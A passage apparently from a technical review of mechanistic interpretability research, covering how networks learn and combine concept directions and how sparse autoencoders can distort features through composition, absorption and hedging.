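Some directions could be called more basic than others if the network learned them first. On this account, early concepts take the free directions until the layer is full, and later concepts are represented as combinations of existing directions. Guo and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues compared networks with layers of different widths at the end of training. Their experiments don't test this account, because a wide network is not an early stage of a narrow one. Testing it requires following a single network while it trains to see the order in which it learns concepts.

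### A layer that is never empty

Weights start out random, so every feature has some direction before training begins. If there are at least as many features as dimensions, these directions normally span the layer. For example, ten thousand random directions of equal length in a layer 350 wide have a feature capacity of about 0.034 each, or 338 in total, out of a maximum of 350. By this measure, the layer is nearly full before it has learned anything. Training changes the lengths of the directions and the overlaps between them, but it does not assign unused directions to new concepts.

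A full layer at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the layer filled up gradually. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 equally important features, at widths from 16 to 512 and many levels of sparsity. In all of them, the total capacity was close to the width. At a width of 512, random directions would reach only about 342, so training does use the space better, but measurements on finished networks can't show when that happens. Elhage and colleagues tracked some of their toy models during training and saw features jump between levels of capacity.

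Other toy experiments give conflicting results on whether a network learns features one at a time. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) compares two versions of a model with 1,024 features. Without superposition, the network learned features in order of importance and reached only about the first 400. With superposition, it learned all 1,024 in parallel. This conflicts with the idea that a network learns concepts in sequence and the late ones have to share directions. However, a random embedding imposed the overlap from the start, so the experiment could not test whether sharing begins partway through training.

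*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) supports a more gradual account, in which training builds superposition step by step. In networks learning two or three tasks at once, the weights first moved almost along a single line, then spread into several directions before the networks generalised. However, directions of weight change are different from the directions that represent concepts in a layer, so a network could change its weights along very few directions and still rearrange hundreds of features.

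### How a direction comes to agree across contexts

Whether a concept has a single direction is also a matter of degree. The step from "circle" to "square" may be one vector for red objects and another for blue objects, in which case the network has no single direction for shape. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) calculated exactly how the agreement between two such steps changes during training.

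Their basic model is a linear network with one hidden layer. It learns to produce a target vector for each input, and the inputs come from four classes: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. One can always write the average activation of a class as

$$\mu(s,c) = \mu_0 + s\,a + c\,b + s\,c\,d$$

where s is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The vector a is the contribution of shape and b the contribution of colour. The vector d is the *interaction*, which covers whatever a sum of shape and colour leaves out. The step from circle to square is 2(a + d) among red objects and 2(a − d) among blue ones. The model assumes that a and d are at right angles, and the cosine similarity of the two steps is then

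$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Without an interaction, α is 1, and both colours share one direction for shape. If d is half as long as a, α is 0.6. If d and a are equally long, α is 0, and a shape probe trained on red objects does no better than chance on blue ones.

The inputs and the targets each have an interaction of their own, with ratios ν_x and ν_y. Yang and colleagues prove that training ends at

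$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

If the targets label shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and the final agreement is perfect, however tangled the inputs are. With ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 1/4, the final agreement is 1/3. Next-word prediction may be closer to the second case, since its targets are words sampled from running text rather than separate labels for each attribute.

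The agreement can rise and then fall on the way to this endpoint, because shape and interaction grow at different speeds. While a component is small, its squared length grows in proportion to its current value and to the component's strength in the inputs and targets. Growth slows once the component is large. In the example with an endpoint of 1/3, shape initially grows at four times the rate of the interaction. Suppose both squared lengths start at 0.0001 in suitable units, so that α starts at 0. When the squared length of a reaches 1, the squared length of d is only about 0.002, and α is 0.996. Shape then slows down while the interaction keeps growing, so α falls towards 1/3.

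Larger initial weights flatten this peak. If both squared lengths start at 1, α never rises above about 0.39 but still ends at 1/3. With very small initial weights, the agreement stays near 1 for a long time, and smaller weights keep it there longer. Anyone who stops training during this stretch will conclude that the network has settled on one clean direction for shape.

In this model, the network first represents a red square as almost a pure sum of "red" and "square", and later adds what is specific to the combination. This is nearly the reverse of a network that assigns separate directions first and uses combinations when it runs out. But the model has only two concepts and plenty of dimensions, so it doesn't show what happens in a crowded layer.

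Yang and colleagues compared the theory with small convolutional networks, a common type of network for images. They used 1,000 computer-generated pictures of three-dimensional shapes for each of the four classes, with size, orientation and background colours varying at random. Over 20 repetitions, larger initial weights lowered the peak agreement, as predicted. Deeper networks ended with higher agreement, and within an eight-layer network agreement was higher in later layers, which an extension of the theory to deep linear networks also predicts. In another convolutional network, agreement did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1. The theory correctly predicts the directions of these effects, but they do not claim that it correctly predicts their sizes. The theory assumes, among other things, that the readout is always the best possible one for the current hidden layer.

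Non-linear functions between layers make agreement harder to reach. With a ReLU, even perfectly clean targets no longer guarantee agreement if the interaction in the inputs is stronger than the shape signal. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide two-layer networks, a ReLU never improves positive agreement and generally weakens it. They tested this on Gemma 4, a language model, by switching off the non-linear function just before the activations they measured. Agreement rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation. Linear probes became only about one percentage point more accurate on average.

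### Sharing that starts by chance

A network with enough neurons to give each feature its own can still put two unrelated features on the same neuron. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Victor Lecomte and colleagues traced this to the random starting weights and called it *incidental polysemanticity*. Their toy model has at least as many neurons as features, and a penalty during training favours representations that use few neurons. Each feature begins with a small random weight on every neuron. Training strengthens these weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount, so each feature's largest weight keeps growing and its other weights vanish. If two features happen to start with their largest weights on the same neuron, both may stay there.

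The chance of such a collision between any two features is 1 in m, where m is the number of neurons. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one displaces the other from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half of the time, the ReLU removes the interference and the pair is stable. There are about n²/2 pairs among n features, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/4m. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons and about 4 in a network with 4,096. Simulations with 256 features agreed with this estimate fairly well.

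The estimate depends on the artificial data, in which no two features are ever active together, so sharing a neuron doesn't increase the loss. If "dog" and "aeroplane" sometimes occurred in the same input, training would tend to move them apart. Most unrelated concepts rarely occur together, so the mechanism may well matter in large networks, but how much is unclear.

An accidental pair looks just like the opposite pairs that toy models form for lack of space, which are equally meaningless. Retraining the network from different random weights should help identify accidental pairs, because their partners should change between runs, while a blend that reflects how concepts are related in the data should reappear.

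### When a new direction is worth its cost

None of this explains why a learner would ever prefer to reuse old directions when it could add a new one. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, answers with the principle of *minimum description length*, according to which the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the model itself and of the errors it leaves. Take a set D of experiences, each written as a vector u, and let S be the space that the learner's current directions span. In its simplest form, the cost is

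$$L(S;D) = \sum_{u\in D} \lVert u-\Pi_S u\rVert^2 + \lambda \dim(S)$$

Here Π_S u is the combination of the current directions closest to u, so the sum adds up the squared errors. The constant λ is the penalty for each dimension. The learner adds a direction only if doing so lowers the total of errors and penalties. Otherwise it keeps representing the experience by the nearest combination of existing directions.

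Suppose the only direction is (1, 0), and the experiences are (3, 4) and (1, 2). This direction captures the first coordinates but not the second coordinates, 4 and 2. Adding (0, 1) removes a squared error of 4² + 2² = 20, so it lowers the total loss if λ, the penalty for adding a direction, is below 20.

Whether a new direction is justified also depends on how often an experience recurs. If an experience has a leftover of length 2, a new direction saves 4 each time it occurs. With a penalty of 10 for adding a direction, two occurrences are not enough to justify one, but three are. Suppose "horse" and "striped" together describe a zebra except for a leftover of length 0.3, always in the same direction. Each zebra then saves only 0.09, so it takes 112 zebras to justify a separate direction. A concept therefore stays a combination if it is rare or close to a combination the learner already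 has.

Under some conditions on which extensions are allowed, Amornbunchornvej proves that adding a direction at right angles to all the leftovers can only raise the cost, and that any worthwhile extension can omit such directions, so its new directions come from errors the learner has made. Amornbunchornvej also proves that, if only one new direction can be added, the best choice is the one along which the leftovers have the largest sum of squares, which is (0, 1) in the example above.

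Amornbunchornvej assumes that learning works this way, reports no experiments, and explicitly does not claim that language models minimise this cost function. The model also matches neural networks only loosely. Its new directions are always at right angles to the old ones, so it has no counterpart to packing, and once the directions span the whole space, no more can be added. A layer of fixed width also has no separate penalty for each dimension it uses, although weight decay penalises long directions.

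The two theories also differ about timing. The description-length criterion implies a threshold, so a new direction should appear abruptly once enough evidence has built up. In the linear model of Yang and colleagues, an interaction present in both inputs and targets starts growing immediately, however weak it is. On a short training run, the two theories could be hard to tell apart, because a component that grows very slowly looks like one that is absent.

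### Teaching a trained model something new

One can also try to give a trained network a new concept without changing its weights. Gal and colleagues did this with an image generator. They used a few pictures of something new to search for an input vector that made the generator produce it, so the vector worked like a new word. Liu and colleagues extended the idea to several concept vectors at once, which a set of pictures shares, with each picture having its own weights on them.

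*Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024) applies the same approach to movements and tasks. The researchers trained a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, on movements paired with descriptions such as "walk". They then froze it and showed it three to five demonstrations of something new, such as jumping jacks. From these they fitted a few concept vectors and a weight ω_k for each. The model's estimate of the noise to remove is

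$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k(\epsilon_k-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where ε_∅ is the estimate with no concept as input and ε_k is the estimate with the k-th concept vector. The researchers report that the frozen model could produce the new behaviour from starting positions that were not in the demonstrations, and could combine it with concepts from its original training.

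The weighted sum combines the model's outputs, not directions in a hidden layer, so it does not by itself show that the model blends existing concepts. The component vectors also begin as random numbers, and the fitting procedure adjusts them along with the weights, so they need not match any concept the model already had. A better test would restrict the components to known concepts and check whether a few related ones are enough. The same test could be applied to the vector of a new word such as "zebra", which would look like a blend if the vectors for "horse", "striped" and perhaps one or two other words were enough to reproduce it.

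*Fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a new task, is less restrictive because the weights can change. It might create new directions or only change how strongly the model uses the old ones. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found mostly the latter in CLIP. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. After fine-tuning, CLIP still used most of the same dictionary entries but gave more weight to those that mattered for the task.

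This result partly reflects the training method, which penalised CLIP for adding or dropping dictionary entries. A comparison model trained with an ordinary L2 penalty kept fewer of the original entries. Even so, the original CLIP's dictionary explained at least three quarters of the variance in both fine-tuned models' activations. Both models stayed close to the original CLIP, and their penalties discouraged larger changes.

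Reweighting can also fail outright. In a toy example from *Sparse Fine-Tuning of Transformers for Generative Tasks* (2025), a model that had learned slowly varying signals had to adapt to rapidly varying ones. Changing only the weights on its existing dictionary entries did not work, because no mixture of those entries came close to the new signals. Changing the entries themselves gave a perfect fit. Learning a new breed of dog presumably requires a much smaller change in a vision model, so reweighting may be enough.

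In language models, the choice of sparse autoencoder can hide whether a new concept has its own direction or combines existing ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders made for the original model to measure how a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 changes when fine-tuned on each of four tasks. This has the advantage of keeping the measuring instrument fixed, but it describes every change in terms of the old directions. If fine-tuning created a separate direction for a new concept, the old autoencoders might still express much of it as a mixture of old directions, making the concept look more like a combination than it is.

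A *crosscoder* avoids part of this problem. It learns one dictionary for several saved copies of a model, but gives each entry a separate direction in each copy. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses this method to follow the features of language models through their original training. The length of an entry's direction in each copy indicates when the feature emerges. Testing whether a model fills its dimensions first and blends existing directions afterwards would also require comparing the angles between directions, to see whether late features start out as combinations of a few earlier ones more often than early features do. No study appears to have shown this in a large model.

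## What sparse autoencoders find when concepts are blended

Researchers choose the features in a toy model, but in a language model they have to find them, most commonly with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The way SAEs learn favours some descriptions of the activations over others, so an SAE can show combinations that the network doesn't use and hide combinations that it does. Comparing an SAE's direction for "zebra" with its directions for "horse" and "striped" therefore can't reliably show whether the network represents "zebra" as a blend.

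### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small separate network that learns from a large sample of activation vectors, usually from one layer of the model under study. It passes each vector h through an encoder and then a decoder:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes one number, called an activation, for each entry, or *latent*, in a dictionary. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, adds a bias and applies σ, which is a ReLU or a stricter function that also sets small positive values to zero. The vector f lists the activations. The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer's width, but few latents are active at a time. One SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 latents, of which about 80 are active on an average token (a word or a piece of one).

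The decoder has one direction per latent. It multiplies the direction of each active latent by its activation and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction ĥ. This is the same kind of sum as the one that builds h from feature directions, so researchers hope that the latents will match the features. The SAE learns by minimising

$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, S measures how heavily the SAE uses its latents, and λ controls the strength of this penalty. S is often the sum of the activations (L1) or an approximation to the number of active latents (L0). TopK SAEs instead keep only the k largest activations.

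*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term in a sparse autoencoder's loss is directly connected to the model's behaviour. The sparsity term reflects a guess that few features are active at once. When two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, training favours the one that better fits that guess.

### Why a frequent pair gets its own latent

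Suppose a layer represents "red" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), so that a red square has the vector (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for red and one for square needs both to be active, with activations that sum to 2. An SAE with a latent for red squares, along (0.71, 0.71), needs only that latent, with an activation of 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, whether the penalty is on the number of active latents or the sum of their activations.

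Latents for pairs take up more of the dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each feature has its own, but 100 if each colour-shape pair does. Pair latents can also incur a larger sparsity penalty when an input contains several objects. If three colours and three shapes appear in all nine combinations, nine pair latents are active, compared with six latents for the separate features. Pair latents therefore give a lower loss mainly when there are few pairs and they appear one at a time.

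*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested such a case using the toy model of superposition, with a two-dimensional layer and four features. The features formed two sets, which we can think of as colours (red or blue) and shapes (square or circle). Every input had one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common. In the model's layer, red and blue pointed in opposite directions, as did square and circle, and the colour axis was at right angles to the shape axis.

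The researchers then trained SAEs on the toy model's activations. When colour and shape were equally strong in every input, all five SAEs in their main comparison learned latents for pairs, and only one learned any true features. Changing the learning rate or sparsity penalty did not solve the problem.

The SAEs learned pairs even more consistently when the two strengths varied independently, although one latent could no longer reconstruct a strong red with a faint square. The L1 penalty partly explains why they still learned pairs. If each strength varies evenly between 0 and 1, latents for the true features have activations that add up to 1.00 on average. Latents for the pairs also reconstruct every input perfectly, using two at a time, and their activations add up to 0.94. The total for pairs is even lower when the strengths are equal, at 0.71, so the penalty doesn't explain why the SAEs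 learned pairs more consistently in the independent case.

No feature appears alone in these data, so arguably they consist of pairs. Anders and colleagues therefore also tried data in which 75 per cent of inputs contained a single feature. The SAEs found the true features more often, but still not reliably. By the same calculation, the true features should now give a lower loss than the alternative (0.63 against 0.77), so some training runs presumably settled on a worse solution.

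A penalty on latents that point in similar directions didn't fix the problem, because the latents for pairs are already opposite or at right angles to one another. They have the same arrangement as the true features, rotated by 45 degrees.

SAEs can lower their loss in a similar way on a feature that forms a curve, such as the circle of weekdays. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that covering the circle with more latents, each active less often, lowered the loss slightly. In a real model, this might leave fewer latents for rare features.

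### How a specific latent takes over a general one

A different distortion occurs when one feature is active only if another is. The word "short" begins with S, so a network that represents both the word and its first letter activates both features on "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that the latent for "short" can include the direction for "starts with S", while the general "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on that word. They call this *absorption*.

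The toy data had four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. One was active on 25 per cent of inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. The researchers then made one of the rarer features appear only when the common one did. The rare feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two directions, and the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present. The SAE still reconstructed the inputs, using one active latent instead of two when both features were present.

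In these data, the rare feature has its own direction, at right angles to the other feature's. It looks like a blend because the SAE's latent for it combines a few related directions with sensible weights, but that combination comes from the SAE.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE had a latent that detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that accounts for both missed words and false alarms). It did not fire on "short", although a linear probe could detect the S and the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe as the general latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

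To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers switched off the "short" latent and measured how strongly the model still preferred S as the first letter. Switching it off had a far larger effect than switching off any other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant. So the information that "short" starts with S passed through this part of the latent.

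"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds that others had published. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active latents. The paper's count is probably too low, because it leaves out words on which the general first-letter latent fires weakly or several latents together absorb the feature. It also leaves out the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the first-letter information to another position in the text.

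Absorption is harder to notice than *feature splitting*, in which several specific latents replace a general one. In one SAE, the feature "starts with L" split into one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. A researcher can find both and combine them. With absorption, the general latent still exists and looks right on most examples, so the researcher has to search for the words it misses.

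Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a case in which the general latent wins. Suppose k specific features from one family, such as apple and banana, are active together. Each consists of a shared "fruit" direction and a part of its own with length α. If the penalty is λ per active latent, a latent for each fruit costs kλ in total. Using only the shared direction costs λ, plus a reconstruction error of kα². The shared latent is cheaper once λ exceeds

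$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two active fruits and about 0.31 for five. The formula predicted the switch to within 15 per cent in all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. Above the threshold, the SAE recovers "fruit" but not the distinction between apple and banana, even if the network represents that distinction.

### When the dictionary is too small

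A smaller dictionary reduces absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than features mixes correlated features together. They call this *hedging* and trace it to the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can mix correlated features into one latent. This happened in experiments with single-latent SAEs and data containing two features at right angles. When the features were independent, the latent matched one of them exactly. When the second feature appeared only with the first, on a fifth of the inputs containing the first, the latent mixed in about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. When the second feature was less likely in the presence of the first, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only in some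 cases of positive correlation.

Mixing two features in one latent can lower the average reconstruction error. Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 30 per cent of inputs and with the second on 10 per cent. A latent for the first feature alone leaves an average squared error of 0.10, because it misses the second feature when both occur. Adding 0.3 parts of the second feature to the latent introduces a small error on inputs with only the first feature, but lowers the average to 0.07.

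Hedging saves limited capacity in the same way that narrow autoencoders did when they shared directions between words that occur together. In that case the small layer was part of the network under study, whereas in hedging it belongs to the sparse autoencoder used to examine the network, so the network itself may keep the features separate.

To measure hedging in language-model SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If an old latent's direction contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the direction should lose that part. They compared this change with the change in an SAE that received no new latents, and subtracted the effect expected from random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present with 65,536.

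In one experiment, researchers added a single latent to an SAE that had 8,192. The new latent responded to style sheets in the code of web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets and other files. The old latent had apparently represented part of the style sheet feature as well as its own.

An SAE can also mix features when it is allowed too few active latents. In a toy experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), two of five features were active on average, but the SAE could use only 1.8 latents. When one feature was positively correlated with the others, the latents for the other features contained a positive amount of it. The amount was negative when the correlation was negative, and there was no mixing without correlation.

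### Latents that work as a group

Even a latent with a clear meaning may have another role when it fires with others. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom recorded which latents were active on the same tokens in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of latents, they divided the number of tokens that activated both by the number that activated at least one. They linked the pairs with high ratios and examined the resulting clusters.

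Most latents belonged to no cluster. In GPT-2 Small, clusters shrank as the dictionary grew from 768 to 49,152 latents. This suggests that some latents cluster because they are too coarse to work alone.

One cluster of latents in Gemma 2 2B responds to "of" after an expression of quantity, including latents for "one of", "some of" and "all of". On "most of", the "some of" and "all of" latents are both active. Their relative strength follows the meaning of the phrase, with the "some of" latent weighted more strongly on "many of" and the "all of" latent more strongly on "almost all of". This resembles blending because a few related directions express another concept, with weights one could roughly predict from what the words mean.

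The dictionary may still cause part of this pattern. Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster in another SAE for the same layer of the same model, with about 22 active latents instead of 80. In that cluster, the expressions fell into more distinct categories, which suggests less combination.

In GPT-2 Small, eight latents respond to days of the week. Seven of them each stand for one day. The eighth seems to modify the others, because it fires with them when the word has no space before it. "Tuesday" is therefore a poor label for it, although it looks like a second Tuesday latent when examined alone.

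Other clusters may reflect uncertainty about what a word means. In GPT-2 Small, different latents are active for "how" in questions such as "how did you meet?" and in expressions of degree such as "how difficult this is". Several are active together when the text fits more than one reading, so two active latents can represent two possible meanings rather than a third concept. Clarke and colleagues looked for clusters they could interpret, so these examples don't show how common each pattern is.

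| Pattern | Likely cause | What a researcher sees | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed latents (Anders and colleagues) | Sparsity penalty, when features occur in frequent pairs | One latent for the pair and none for its parts | More room for pairs |
| Absorption (*A is for Absorption*) | Sparsity penalty, when one feature implies another | A general latent with gaps, and a specific latent that contains its direction | More absorption |
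| Hedging (*Feature Hedging*) | Reconstruction error, when correlated features lack their own latents | A latent with some of another feature mixed in | Less hedging |
| Clusters (Clarke and colleagues) | Several, including composition and ambiguous text | Latents whose meaning depends on which others are active | Fewer and smaller clusters |

### What the activations cannot show

Better training might remove some of these errors, but *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that no method can identify a network's features from the activations of one layer alone. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe patterns in the vectors, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

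Its simplest example is again a layer that represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Even if later layers read colour and shape separately, an SAE with four latents will learn the four pairs. Changing the sparsity penalty probably won't help, because the pairs remain the sparser description. One could design a method that looks for colours and shapes, but one would need to know in advance that the model uses them.

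In another example, a layer of ten neurons computes the square of a number x. The next layer reads x² along one direction, and the other nine dimensions are a by-product of the calculation. Nothing in the activations makes that direction stand out. An SAE would divide the activations into several directions, and probably none of them would represent x².

SAEs don't always learn a feature for each pair of concepts. When three colours and three shapes appear in all nine combinations, separate colour and shape features give a sparser description, and a well-tuned SAE should find them. But the network might still be using the pairs. The sparser description can therefore differ from the one the network uses, whether it consists of pairs or separate features.

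The geometry of the activations can show that they are sums of parts, but not whether the model uses the whole or the parts as its units. If the step from red to blue is the same for squares and circles, the vectors for the four coloured shapes form a parallelogram, which we can detect without looking at later layers. But a later layer could still have a separate neuron for each coloured shape and never use colour by itself.

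A commenter on the post objected to studying weights instead of activations. The weights of a classifier that separates A from B don't reveal what A and B are, so judging whether a model is safe also requires looking at its inputs. This is a good reason to keep using activations, but it doesn't show that they are enough.

The post suggests using information from other layers or from the weights. For example, a method could look for features in several layers at once and penalise the number of connections between them. Crosscoders and similar tools partly do this, but the Apollo researchers doubted that any public method in its basic form could handle all their examples. Those examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often SAEs mislead people in practice.

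Interventions can supply some of the missing information. In the absorption study, researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the "short" latent and showed that the model used that part separately, but they had labelled words and a probe to identify it. Switching off a whole latent for red squares would be less informative because it removes colour and shape together. The model's behaviour would change regardless of whether later layers use the pair or its parts.

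*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) gives direct evidence that many latents depend on the SAE as well as on the model. It compared nine SAEs that started from different random weights, and about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. A latent that keeps reappearing is less likely to be an accident, but it can still be wrong, since Anders and colleagues repeatedly got the same incorrect pairs.

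### A zebra latent with three explanations

Suppose an SAE for a vision model has a latent for zebras, and its direction is close to the sum of "horse" and "striped". This could happen in at least three ways. The network may represent zebras as a blend of those two directions. It may merely activate "horse" and "striped" together, with zebras common enough that the SAE lowers its sparsity penalty by giving the pair a single latent. Or the network may give "zebra" its own direction. Every zebra is striped and shaped like a horse, so the zebra latent could then absorb both general directions, as the latent for "short" absorbed "starts with S".

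The same SAE can also make a combination look simple. If the latents for "horse" and "striped" don't activate on zebras, the list of active latents contains only "zebra", which a reader could easily mistake for a separate, basic concept. Comparing the latents' directions would reveal the overlap, but wouldn't show whether the overlap came from the network.

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes can help identify hedging. If the "striped" part disappears from the zebra latent once the dictionary is large enough, hedging probably caused it. If it remains or grows, absorption could still explain it, since larger dictionaries absorb more.

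### Attempts to reduce the errors

*Matryoshka SAEs* counter absorption by training small dictionaries inside a larger one. For example, the first 128 latents might have to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 512, and so on. If a general latent failed to fire on some examples of its concept, the small dictionaries would reconstruct those examples poorly, because they lack the specific latents that could make up for it. But *Feature Hedging* points out that small dictionaries hedge more, so the method reduces absorption but increases hedging.

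Hedging makes the general latent respond to the specific features, while absorption keeps it inactive when they are present. Because these errors have opposite effects, Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries an adjustable weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 nearly cancelled the two errors and gave almost perfect latents.

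They then trained such SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents. Each dictionary's weight was a fixed fraction of the next larger one's. With a fraction of about 0.75, the SAEs did better than both a standard SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting, on detecting concepts with few latents, and on a test of targeted interventions, and they still did well on absorption. However, higher fractions did better on a related intervention test, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They also don't expect one setting to balance the errors for every latent.

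In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that L1 and TopK favour absorption when reconstruction is equally good, because both are applied to one input at a time. Their method adds a penalty that takes the L2 norm of each latent's activations across a batch of inputs, then adds the norms for pairs of latents with similar directions.

Suppose 20 inputs contain only a general feature and five contain both the general feature and a specific one, all with strength 1. Without absorption, the general latent is active 25 times and the specific latent five times, all with strength 1. With absorption, the general latent is active 20 times with strength 1, and the specific latent is active five times with strength 1.41. The L1 penalty falls from 30 without absorption to about 27 with it, so minimizing L1 encourages absorption. The new penalty rises from √25 + √5, or about 7.2, to √20 + √10,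 or about 7.6, so minimizing it discourages absorption.

The guarantee holds only if the general feature is strong enough on inputs where the specific one is absent. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1 per cent of 4,555 absorption pairs met this condition in SAEs with 65,536 latents. This percentage measures how widely the theory applies, not how much absorption the method removes. They also report that the method reduces splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse.

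Progress also depends on how researchers measure the errors. *Tree SAE* (2026), which introduces a method for learning hierarchies of features, measures composition by averaging each latent's similarity to its most similar neighbour. A high average suggests that latents share information. But the incorrect pairs in the two-dimensional toy model would get a perfect score, because no two of them point in similar directions.

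*MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a second SAE alongside the first and penalises latents in the first whose directions the second SAE can rebuild from a few components. This should discourage latents such as "red square" when the network uses only "red" and "square". However, if the network represents "zebra" as a blend of a few related directions, the penalty would also discourage the first SAE from learning the "zebra" direction.

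## Testing whether a concept is a combination of others

*MetaSAEs* treats a latent as faulty if a second SAE can rebuild its direction from a few components. Researchers originally used this test to measure how many latents are combinations. They found a great many, which suggests that an SAE's dictionary is not a list of basic units. However, a newer study found that dictionaries of very different sizes share many features, as one would expect if basic units exist.

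### Rebuilding one dictionary from another

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They tested completeness by moving latents between eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs), ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

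If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had the information and now adds it to the reconstruction twice. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the latents that had no close counterpart lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 per cent.

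Latents with a close counterpart in the smaller SAE are often narrower versions of it, as expected from feature splitting. Leask and colleagues give the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, which became three latents in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded text. One explanation is that the network has several narrow features with similar directions, which a small dictionary has to represent with a single latent. Another is that the narrow latents are similar because each contains the same general feature plus something else. The researchers also found latents that looked like sums, because they resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

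To find out how common sums are, they trained a *meta-SAE*. An ordinary SAE learns from activation vectors, whereas a meta-SAE learns from the directions of an ordinary SAE's latents. Each direction d_i is one training example, and the meta-SAE tries to write it as a sum of a few shared directions u_j:

$$d_i \approx \sum_j g_{ij}\,u_j$$

Most of the weights g_ij are zero. The meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 Small SAE. It had only 2,304 entries, called *meta-latents*, so it had to reuse them across directions. On average, four meta-latents were active for each direction.

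The meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

Many meta-latents also closely matched latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from a small ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the components are not specific to meta-SAEs, because the small SAE learned its directions from activations.

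### How much 55 per cent means

The figure is an average, and it leaves almost half of the variance unexplained. Whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the part that the meta-SAE missed.

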